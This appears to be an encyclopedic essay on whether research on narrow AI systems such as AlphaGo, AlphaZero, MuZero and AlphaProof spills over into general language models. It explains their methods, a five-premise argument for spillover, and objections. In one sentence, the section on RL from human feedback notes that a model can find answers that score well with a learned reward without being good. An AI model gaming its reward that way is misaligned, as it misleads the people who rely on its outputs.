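# Research spillover from harmless narrow systems to general AI capability

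## Narrow systems, general models and what can pass between them

Research spillover in artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when work on one kind of system makes another kind more capable. It matters for safety when the first kind can do almost no harm and the second can do a lot. AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is an example of the first kind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's top professionals, by four games to one. Someone who stole a copy could use it only to cheat at Go. Yet DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that Google's latest Gemini models, which work with text, images, video and computer code, use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

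Hassabis did not list the techniques, and a company celebrating an anniversary has reasons to claim that its most famous success led to its current product. But in a post that Google published just after the match, DeepMind's founders were already describing games as a place to develop and test algorithms on the way to general-purpose AI. They called AlphaGo's methods "general purpose" and hoped to apply some of them to other problems, so if those methods did reach general models, that was what the founders intended.

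A narrow AI system is built for one task or family of tasks, such as Go or formal proof, and is useless outside it. A general model handles many kinds of task, and today is usually a large language model with further training. Spillover, in the strict sense, is a gain in general capability caused by research for a narrow system. If general models would have gained the same ability at the same time without any research on Go, there was no spillover from that research, even if the methods look alike.

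One can judge a system such as AlphaGo at two levels. The artifact level covers what the finished system can do and what harm follows from using or sharing it. The research level covers the methods, findings, people and tools behind the system. If a company shares the paper, and not just the trained Go program, readers get a training method they can try on problems other than Go.

Neither "narrow" nor "harmless" has a precise boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI by the ability to perform a variety of tasks. It counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two models of biological molecules, as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many different problems about molecules. Someone who regards those problems as one family would call both models narrow. "Harmless" means that the direct harm from using or sharing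 a system is negligible, and many narrow systems don't meet that standard. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* uses biology as its main example, arguing that an expert who wants to develop a new bioweapon needs a model with strong biological capabilities, not general intelligence. Game programs and theorem provers easily meet the standard, so the question of spillover is clearest for them.

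### How AlphaGo works

Go is hard for computers because a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes some 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many for any program to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which cuts the search down with two neural networks, large adjustable functions that training fits to data. The policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on plausible moves. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so AlphaGo doesn't have to follow every line to the end.

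The team first trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions outside the training data, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

Imitation trains a network to play like people, but the goal was to win. The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself (self-play) and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Training made the moves it had played slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. This is crude, since a lost game may contain many good moves, but over many games the good moves appear more often in wins. The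 new policy beat the imitation policy in more than 80% of their games.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, measures the same improvement in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) using results against Pachi, an open-source Go program. Dean reports that the policy network won 11% of games before self-play training and 85% after. The second figure matches the original paper, and the network won those games with no lookahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. But in the original paper, the 11% belongs to an earlier network that had learned only from human games, not to AlphaGo's own imitation policy. The head-to-head result of 80% is therefore the better measure of what self-play added.

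The third stage produced the value network. The team first trained it on complete human games, which it memorized. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a network can learn to recognize the game instead of evaluating the position. To prevent this, the team had the improved policy play itself about 30 million times and trained the network on one position from each game. The errors on training and new games were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

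During a game, AlphaGo uses its networks in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, guided by estimates of which are promising. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every step it chooses the move with the best combination of results so far and a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has tried less often. When it reaches a new position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages two estimates, one from the value network and one from a quick game played to the end by a fast and much weaker policy. It then adds the result to the record of every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most often. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a larger version running on many machines beat the European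 champion Fan Hui 5–0.

Few of AlphaGo's parts were new. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates MCTS to 2006 and treats AlphaGo as the culmination of decades of research. The rule for updating the policy after each game, which Dean identifies as the basic REINFORCE method, dates from 1992. If a general model uses a similar rule, its developers may have taken it from AlphaGo or from the older literature that DeepMind used.

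### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaGo uses search only when it plays. Its successors also use search to train. The change came in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with a single one that gives both move probabilities *p* and a value *v*, and trained it in a loop:

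1. In each position of a self-play game, MCTS runs 1,600 simulations with the current network as its guide. The share of visits that each move receives forms a second set of probabilities, π.
2. The program picks its move according to π, and so on until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to π and *v* comes closer to *z*.
4. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

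Step 3 reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. The loop works without human examples because search improves on the network that guides it. The moves that MCTS selects after 1,600 simulations are usually much stronger than the network's initial suggestions, so they can serve as training targets. Training on them improves the network's suggestions, which makes the next search stronger too.

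After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice, which shows roughly how much search contributes during play. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

AlphaZero applied the loop to games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) removed the remaining tricks that depended on the symmetry of the Go board and ran one algorithm, with almost identical settings, on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. About 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generated the training games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program full of hand-written chess knowledge,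 after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and its strength rose faster than Stockfish's when both had more time per move.

AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess cannot play shogi. AlphaZero is an unusually clear example of a system that is narrow at the artifact level but fairly general at the research level.

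### The selection rule and Move 37

The rule that steers each simulation shows how such a program can arrive at a move that its own policy network rates as improbable. At every step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the probability the policy initially gave the move. N is the number of visits to that move, N_total is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is large for a move with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as that move gets more visits.

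Suppose that c is 1.5, and that 99 simulations have divided between two moves.

| | P | Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 90 | 0.082 | 0.602 |
| Move B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.015 | 0.615 |

The policy rated A fifty times as probable as B, and the search has visited A ten times as often. But the next simulation goes to B, because A's 90 visits have removed most of its bonus and B has the better results. The program would still play A after that simulation, because it plays the most visited move and A is far ahead. If both Q values stayed the same, B would become the most visited move at about 335 visits in total, well within the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero used for each move during training. An improbable move needs clearly better results to overtake a probable one, so with a Q of 0.58 instead of 0.60, B would have scored 0.595 and the next simulation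 would have gone to A.

Something similar happened in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Its 37th move surprised the commentators, who almost unanimously said that no human would play it. In its post after the match, Google put the chance of a human choosing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this estimate came from the imitation policy. The DeepMind team also used that policy to supply P in AlphaGo's search, because they had found that it worked better there than the stronger self-play policy, presumably because human choices are more varied. Move 37 therefore started with almost no bonus and needed a high Q to be chosen. The blog essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* attributes that high Q to the self-play stage of training, and adds that a second training run might never have explored such moves and so never have learned their value.

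AlphaGo's Move 37 illustrates that reinforcement learning and search can take a system beyond the examples it started from, which developers of general models also want. The move's rarity doesn't prove that it was strong, and humans play rare moves too. Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game AlphaGo lost, had the same estimated chance of being played, 1 in 10,000.

### How a general model is made

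Developers of a general model start with pretraining. They collect internet-scale text and other data and train a very large network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining is imitation, like the first stage of AlphaGo's training, but the examples cover nearly everything people write about rather than a single game. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not consistently give helpful answers.

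Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, which teaches it to respond in the same way. Many then apply RL from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. This reward is only a learned estimate of what people like, so a model under training can find answers that score well without being good.

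Some tasks allow a better reward, called a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed software tests and valid proofs as possible checks. The model attempts a problem, the check scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because this process doesn't need a learned model to judge quality, developers can run it on a very large scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits this kind of training with most of the recent progress of language models on reasoning benchmarks, and says that two systems established it independently: o1, from the American company OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Go is similar in that a simple rule can determine the result of a finished game, and AlphaGo's policy also learned from that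 result alone.

RL mostly improves these models' chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. In this text, a model can break a problem into steps, try an approach, notice an error and start again. A longer chain uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained system rather than to train it. The accuracy of both o1 and R1 kept rising as they used more inference compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, treats inference compute as roughly exchangeable with training compute on hard reasoning problems. AlphaZero also played better with more thinking time, but it used MCTS, which keeps an explicit tree and a count of visits to each move instead of one running text.

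### The channels of spillover

Methods are the most obvious thing to pass from narrow research to general models, and some have already spread from games to other fields. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues point out that temporal-difference learning, a way of training value estimates, first appeared in a program for checkers and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in one for Go, and that very similar algorithms later did well in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. For any given method, though, one has to separate absorption, which is taking it over from earlier narrow work, from reinvention, which is arriving at it independently and involves no spillover. A shared "Alpha" name is a poor guide to whether methods were absorbed. Dean sees no conceptual inheritance from AlphaGo in three later DeepMind systems, AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve, whereas Hassabis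 introduces AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, by comparing it with AlphaGo's search for the best move.

Experimental findings from narrow systems can influence general models even when no algorithm is carried over. AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can reach superhuman strength in Go without human examples, and the AlphaZero experiments measured how playing strength grows with time per move. A language model developer can act on such results, by pursuing reinforcement learning or letting the model think longer, without reusing any code. This influence is hard to trace because it may leave no sign in the finished model.

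Spillover also happens through people and money. Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and their successor MuZero, later co-founded ReflectionAI. Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* presents the company under the words "From AlphaGo to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Researchers who change projects take with them skills that aren't recorded in papers. Publicity also attracts money. Plaat writes that after AlphaGo's victories, founders created many start-ups and established technology companies took up AI research. Most of that effect would have followed from the victories whatever method had produced them.

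The remaining channel is hardware and code. DeepMind adapted AlphaGo's method to chip layout (AlphaChip), matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) and sorting routines (AlphaDev), with improvements that Dean puts at 5 to 30%. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time, so a gain there benefits a language model through the machine it runs on, even if the model's developers don't know the Go research.

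## The case that harmless narrow research builds general AI

Methods, findings and people can all move from a Go program to a general model. The claim that they are likely to, and that the harmlessness of the Go program is no safeguard, rests on five premises:

1. Games and formal problems are cheap places to test ideas about learning and search.
2. Researchers who work on them value ideas that don't depend on the particular game or problem, and try to remove the parts that do.
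3. They publish their results, or the results stay inside laboratories that also build general models.
4. Those laboratories can therefore use the results in general models.
5. The harmlessness of a narrow system is a fact about the artifact, and gives no information about what the research adds elsewhere.

If all five premises are true, research on a harmless system can still make general models more capable, and testing that system will not reveal this. Developers themselves assert most of these premises.

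### Cheap tests

Advocates of AI research on games long defended the field by describing game problems as "comparably cheap, simplified representatives of real world tasks", according to *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (Risi and Preuss, 2020). They argued that researchers could improve algorithms more easily on games than by modelling reality. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Antonoglou says DeepMind chose video games for a similar reason. He says the founders needed a way to measure progress, and video games were complex but controlled.

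Game-playing programs can get feedback easily, although AlphaZero's training took thousands of chips. Every game ends with an undisputed result, nobody gets hurt when the program loses, and the program can play as often as the hardware allows. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

Researchers can also change one component of a game-playing system and measure the effect on its score, whereas an assistant that answers open-ended questions has no comparable score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, to test whether learning from the results of a search works better than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without any search. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same, changed only the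 method, and ran both versions on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

Formal mathematics has the same advantage. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check them. The reasoning of large language models is hard to verify, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, but a proof in Lean either passes the check or fails it.

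Besides MCTS, Antonoglou cites PPO, an RL algorithm that researchers developed on games and later used to train language models on human feedback. But he also calls games limiting, because the real world is messy, unbounded and harder than the most complex game. An idea that works in a game still has to be tested outside games.

### What each successor to AlphaGo left out

What researchers remove when they rebuild a system can show whether they prefer portable ideas. DeepMind rebuilt AlphaGo three times in less than four years, and each version needed less human knowledge.

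| What people supplied | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to learn from | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-designed Go features | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetries of the board | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules for looking ahead | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A score or final result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using human games. A method that starts by imitating experts works only where experts have left a large record, and Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaGo Zero paper that such data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Training on it may also limit how good the system can become. A method that needs no examples can at least be tried on problems that nobody has solved.

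Engineers chose AlphaGo's hand-designed features to help the network read a Go position. AlphaGo Zero receives only the positions of the stones, so someone who applies the method to another problem doesn't first have to work out which quantities matter there. The team also dropped the quick games that AlphaGo played to the end during its search, which required a separate fast policy for Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in their blog post *AlphaGo Zero* that these changes, along with merging AlphaGo's two networks, improve performance and "make it more general".

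Making the program more general did not make it weaker. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. The match was not a controlled experiment, but the Go knowledge was clearly unnecessary. Researchers in this position don't have to choose between a stronger program and a more portable one, which makes the premise about their preferences easier to believe.

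The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that researchers would have to replace to teach the program a different game: the rules, the scoring convention, the grid shape of the input and the symmetries of the board. AlphaZero removed the symmetries from that list. Rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent position, so the earlier programs could turn each position into eight training examples. This does not work in chess, where pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, even for Go.

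Two smaller changes had the same purpose. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess can end in a draw. It also uses almost all the same search settings for every game, whereas the team had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search for Go. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues describe chess and shogi as arguably less suited to AlphaGo's networks, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and captured shogi pieces return to play. AlphaZero still mastered both games, and at Go it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

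AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules of the game to determine the position after each imagined move, the legal moves at every point in the tree, and whether the game was over. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that dependence on rules or an accurate simulator prevents the direct use of such programs in robotics, industrial control or "intelligent assistants". An assistant, for example, would need exact rules for what its user will do next, and no one can write those.

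MuZero replaces the rules with a model that it learns from experience. The model has three functions:

- *s*₀ = *h*(*o*). The representation function *h* turns an observation *o*, such as a board or several frames of a video game, into a hidden state *s*₀, which is a large array of numbers.
- (*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ). The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an imagined action *a*ₖ, and predicts the immediate reward *r*ₖ and the next hidden state.
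- (*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ). The prediction function *f* gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search applies *h* once to the current position and then uses *g* and *f* at each new point in the tree, so it can look ahead without using the real game. In training, MuZero takes a stretch of play from its own records and runs its model through the next five actions. It then adjusts all three functions together to better match the predicted rewards to the real ones, the move probabilities to the results of the search, and the values to what happened later. The hidden states only have to preserve what helps the model predict those three quantities, so they don't have to resemble the board.

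MuZero can also learn tasks that have no opponent and give rewards along the way. In video games, it trains its value estimate on the target

*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*u*ₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ*ν*ₜ₊ₙ

Here each *u* is a reward that MuZero received, and *ν*ₜ₊ₙ is the search's estimate of the rewards still to come after *n* steps. The discount γ, which was 0.997 for Atari, makes later rewards count slightly less. This target lets MuZero learn from part of a long task before the task ends.

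Without being given the rules, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go. On 57 Atari games, it scored higher than the previous best program in 42. But search helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times as much search time as in training, while in Atari the improvement stopped at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. The method also assumed that an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

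As the last row of the table shows, every version needs a score. A Go board or a games console provides one automatically, but most requests to an assistant do not. The sequence strongly supports the premise that researchers try to make their methods portable, but even the final version still needed a score, which is the hardest thing to replace outside games.

### Who gets the results

DeepMind published the methods behind all four programs, and the MuZero paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program that other engineers could follow. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, but didn't publish the full method until November 2025, in *Nature*. For almost 16 months, the company, which also builds Gemini, had the method while outsiders had little more than the announcement.

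Antonoglou says that researchers no longer share breakthroughs as they used to. He suspects that companies are keeping versions of AlphaZero's training loop for language models as trade secrets. A secret method still helps the company that has it, though other developers of general models can't use it as they could a published one. The premise that narrow research helps build general AI fails only for a group that neither publishes nor builds general models, and even then its researchers may later take their skills to a company that does.

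DeepMind deliberately moved towards general methods. When it retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, Hassabis and Silver announced that the AlphaGo research team would turn to "developing advanced general algorithms", according to Digital Trends.

Risi and Preuss consider it possible but "utterly difficult" to transfer a whole solution from a complex game to a different field, and expect researchers to recombine parts instead. Antonoglou describes reusing one such part, AlphaZero's training loop, by replacing its search with something that suits text. Developers can generate several answers with a language model, use a reward model or the language model itself to rate them, and train the model to imitate the best. Because this idea is so abstract, it is easy to reuse but also hard to trace.

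Antonoglou says that YouTube has used MuZero for video compression and that Tesla used it in a version of its self-driving software. Both uses are narrow, so they show that the method can be applied outside games but don't show any gain in general capability.

The premise about harmlessness needs no such evidence, because it follows from the difference between a system and the research that produced it. An evaluator could test AlphaZero for years and find only that it plays very strong chess, but the results would not cover the training loop that produced it. For the same reason, a system's harmlessness is not evidence that the research behind it is dangerous.

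### What the developers say

The strongest claim in Hassabis's anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, is that AlphaProof, a narrow system, helped to lay "the foundation for our most capable general models". AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers, performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Hassabis describes its approach as "inspired by AlphaGo", which is more cautious than the claim that current Gemini models use techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. That more direct claim is hard to check without knowing which techniques it refers to. Hassabis also expects AlphaGo's search and planning methods, combined with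 specialized tools and Gemini's models of the world, to be critical for artificial general intelligence.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to extend AlphaProof's approach to general agents, which act on their own in many settings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science. They say future agents should learn mainly from experience, meaning data the agents produce by acting and observing the consequences.

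AlphaProof is Silver and Sutton's first example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton propose a similar approach for agents that learn over months or years, with rewards based on measurable events. A health assistant's rewards could be based on a person's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results.

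The evidence from AlphaProof is limited to mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the *Nature* paper on the system, concludes that large-scale learning from experience can produce complex mathematical reasoning. Extending the approach to health and language teaching is a proposal, which Silver is now pursuing at a company called Ineffable Intelligence, as Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes.

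Silver and Sutton also concede a point that weakens the case. They write that agents trained in games and simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems without precisely defined rewards. When language models trained on human text turned out to be far more general, developers "largely discarded" learning from experience. Human judgments replaced learned value estimates, and knowledge from text reduced the need to explore. The methods behind AlphaZero and MuZero were public and portable during those years, and laboratories were free to use them. General models still advanced mainly by other means, so all five premises can be true for years while narrow research contributes little to general models.

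### What the argument leaves open

Like Hassabis, Silver and Sutton have a reason to see an influence, because they have spent their careers on reinforcement learning. Their concession about the discarded methods is more credible than praise would be, though it also suits their argument that the field should return to those methods.

Deep Think's approach could be described as "inspired by AlphaGo" even if its developers simply remembered that search and self-play had once worked very well. Showing that it was derived from AlphaGo would require identifying a method that both systems use and tracing how it got from one to the other. *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), written for the Computer History Museum, also credits games with advancing deep learning. It calls AlphaGo's victory one of the most influential demonstrations of deep learning's superiority over older AI, which is influence through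 a finding and its publicity rather than through a method.

Even a proven transfer might have made little difference. The premises show that laboratories *can* use the results of narrow research, but not that general models gained anything they would otherwise have lacked. If a language model team would have worked out the same method on its own a month later, all five premises could still be true, and the narrow research would have brought general capability forward by a month at most.

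The argument also applies far beyond games. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, and replacing AlphaGo's older design with it raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Image recognition has cheap tests, portable methods and published results, and an image classifier can be as harmless as a Go program. Anyone who worries about Go research because of these five premises has the same reason to worry about much of machine learning. Singling out one line of research requires an estimate of how much it contributed to general AI.

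Google DeepMind treats narrow research's contribution to general AI as a benefit. Its AlphaProof announcement opens with the promise of artificial general intelligence for science and technology, and Hassabis lists the influence on general models among AlphaGo's achievements. The contribution is a reason to warn against narrow research only if more capable general models, or their earlier arrival, would do more harm than good. Safety researchers call unwanted contributions "capabilities externalities", and under one proposed checklist, authors would consider them before publishing.

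People who welcome the influence may still fear the technology. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (August 2026) presents a video in which Hassabis explains why he worries about AI going rogue. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to increase some risks, because they would act for long periods with fewer chances for people to intervene, and might be harder to interpret once they stop reasoning in human ways. Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change it, developers could correct a bad reward gradually, and the time physical experiments take might slow AI's self-improvement.

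## Two opposing cases: that little was passed on, and that narrow AI can be built alone

There are two main objections to the worry that harmless narrow research advances general AI. The first is that general models owe little to game-playing programs, so there was never much spillover. The second is that society can build narrow tools and decline to build general AI, whatever methods the two share.

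### AlphaGo as a combination of older parts

Dean writes that most of AlphaGo's pieces are familiar to students in a reinforcement learning class. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which suit grids such as images and had recently succeeded at image classification, and MCTS, which earlier Go programs had already used. In Dean's account, the new idea was to use the learned networks in that search, and the rest was scale and careful engineering. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who calls AlphaGo "a very, very simple program" in the documentary about the match.

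If this is right, combining learned networks with tree search is the only method that language model researchers could have got from AlphaGo rather than from the older literature.

But a list of parts can't show how much was passed on, because it leaves out the finding that this combination could beat a top professional. It also leaves out AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which Antonoglou suspects companies of secretly adapting to language models.

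Dean also reports that, outside games, MuZero's general approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4% and memory allocation on chips by about 4%. These gains can save Google a lot of money, but they are small, and both problems have a clear score, as games do. Someone who thinks little was passed on can ask why the same methods should have done more for language, which is harder to score. The comparison is weak because engineers had probably already optimized both systems for years, leaving little to gain.

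### The route through text

According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentator's history of DeepMind, general models got most of their breadth from text, and the company was slow to see how important text was. In this account, DeepMind pursued reinforcement learning (RL), and Hassabis thought little of language models. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever bet on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and on the idea that compressing data well amounts to intelligence. The GPT models proved more general, and the two approaches merged only when developers began training language models with RL from human feedback.

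The two routes were less separate than this suggests. Sutskever was a co-author of the 2016 AlphaGo paper, so at least one person had worked on both. The commentator, who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, also admits that laboratories like it follow a path DeepMind opened and that much of their work imitates DeepMind's. The commentator doesn't say which work, but the admission fits poorly with the claim that DeepMind's approach simply lost.

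*The Second Half* lists massive language pretraining, scale in data and computation, and the idea of reasoning and acting as the ingredients of the recipe that now works across many tasks. None of these is specific to games. But the essay also explains the recipe in terms of reinforcement learning, and describes superhuman systems such as AlphaGo as hard to imagine without reinforcement learning.

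Pretraining had to come first because reinforcement learning (RL) can only strengthen behaviour that a system already shows some of the time. AlphaZero could start from random play because one player wins every finished game of Go, so there is always something to reinforce. If an untrained language model chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a problem has one correct answer that is ten tokens long, the model will write that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward and never learns. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for RL to work, and nothing in AlphaZero's method could have replaced it.

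This establishes that game research alone would not have produced general models, but reinforcement learning may still have added a good deal once pretraining was in place. James Tillman thinks it did. His *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, attributes a recent speed-up in general AI progress to greater use of inference compute, chiefly in long chains of thought trained on verifiable rewards. The speed-up would count as spillover only if that training drew on research into narrow systems.

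### Graepel's claim that search never arrived

In an autumn 2026 essay in MIT Technology Review, Thore Graepel, another co-author of the AlphaGo paper, argues that language models still lack the most important part of AlphaGo. ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, which introduced the essay to Japanese readers, summarizes his argument that Move 37 came from a search that compared possible continuations, and that language models, which keep predicting the next token, have no such process. Sina's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) covers the argument and the dispute that followed in detail in Chinese.

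Graepel uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In AlphaGo, the policy network served as System 1 and the search as System 2. Graepel regards a language model as a very highly trained System 1. He accepts that chain of thought improves results, especially in mathematics and code. But the same next-token prediction produces both the intermediate steps and the answer, so he thinks the model gets more intuition but no independent way to test it.

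According to Sina, Graepel finds three things missing:

- A language model keeps no explicit record of the hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each, what the evidence is and which questions remain open. AlphaGo's tree was such a record.
- It does not separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, because both are tangled together in the network's weights.
- It often makes up its explanations afterwards, so the reasoning it writes may not be how it reached the answer.

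He says that people in medicine or engineering need to know whether an error came from bad evidence, a false assumption or a faulty inference, and that a plausible story written afterwards won't help them find out which.

Graepel overstates the contrast with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's search judged new positions partly with a value network, which is also trained intuition, so its deliberate search relied on intuition at almost every step. Graepel's claim is also about how language models work, not how well they perform, so a model could keep solving harder problems and still lack a separate search.

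David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all three charges apply to people. Humans have no inspectable record of their beliefs, can't separate knowledge from its use and often invent explanations after the fact. Duvenaud asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided. They do better with pen and paper, and better still when they strictly follow the scientific method. He argued that good reasoning comes from a structured process, not a stream of consciousness. Duvenaud replied that language models with similar tools would then meet Graepel's definition, and asked whether Graepel planned to build such a system.

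It more or less is. Graepel's proposed system would keep an explicit record of what is confirmed, in doubt or ruled out, and would treat reasoning as a series of actions that change this record, such as drawing a conclusion, splitting a problem or choosing an experiment. Language models would propose the actions and help to assess the evidence. A separate judge would score each action by how much uncertainty it removed. Duvenaud's second question therefore undermines the title of Graepel's essay, which denies that language models reason, but not his main point, because if the missing part is a structure around the model, someone still has to build it.

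Another critic told Graepel that language models already do too many things well for his complaint to matter. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one decide on medical treatment. The critic conceded that the models did not yet meet these tests, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the models' design. This implies that better training will be enough, whereas Graepel expects the models to need a different design.

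There is some evidence for his third charge. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" of openly available reasoning models had almost no causal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. The written reasoning is clearly a poor guide to what the model is doing. But AlphaGo would also often have chosen the same move with half as many simulations, so wasted steps don't distinguish a chain of thought from a search. The difference is that AlphaGo's record determined its move, whereas a language model can act on different reasoning from what it writes.

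Language models may have learned to search inside the chain of thought, without a search tree. Tillman observes that models learn many of the most effective ways to use more computation, rather than having them applied from outside. Some models also keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they ever used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and describes it as recent and still hard for laboratories to master. MuZero already did this in Go in 2019. General models have therefore gained at least part of what search gave narrow systems, but several years later and apparently without the tree.

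Graepel's position is compatible with the claim that Gemini already uses techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero if those techniques are forms of reinforcement learning. Hassabis also writes about combining AlphaGo's search with Gemini as if that work were unfinished. He describes one system in which Google DeepMind is doing this, an AI "co-scientist" that is built with search and reasoning principles from AlphaGo and has agents debate hypotheses.

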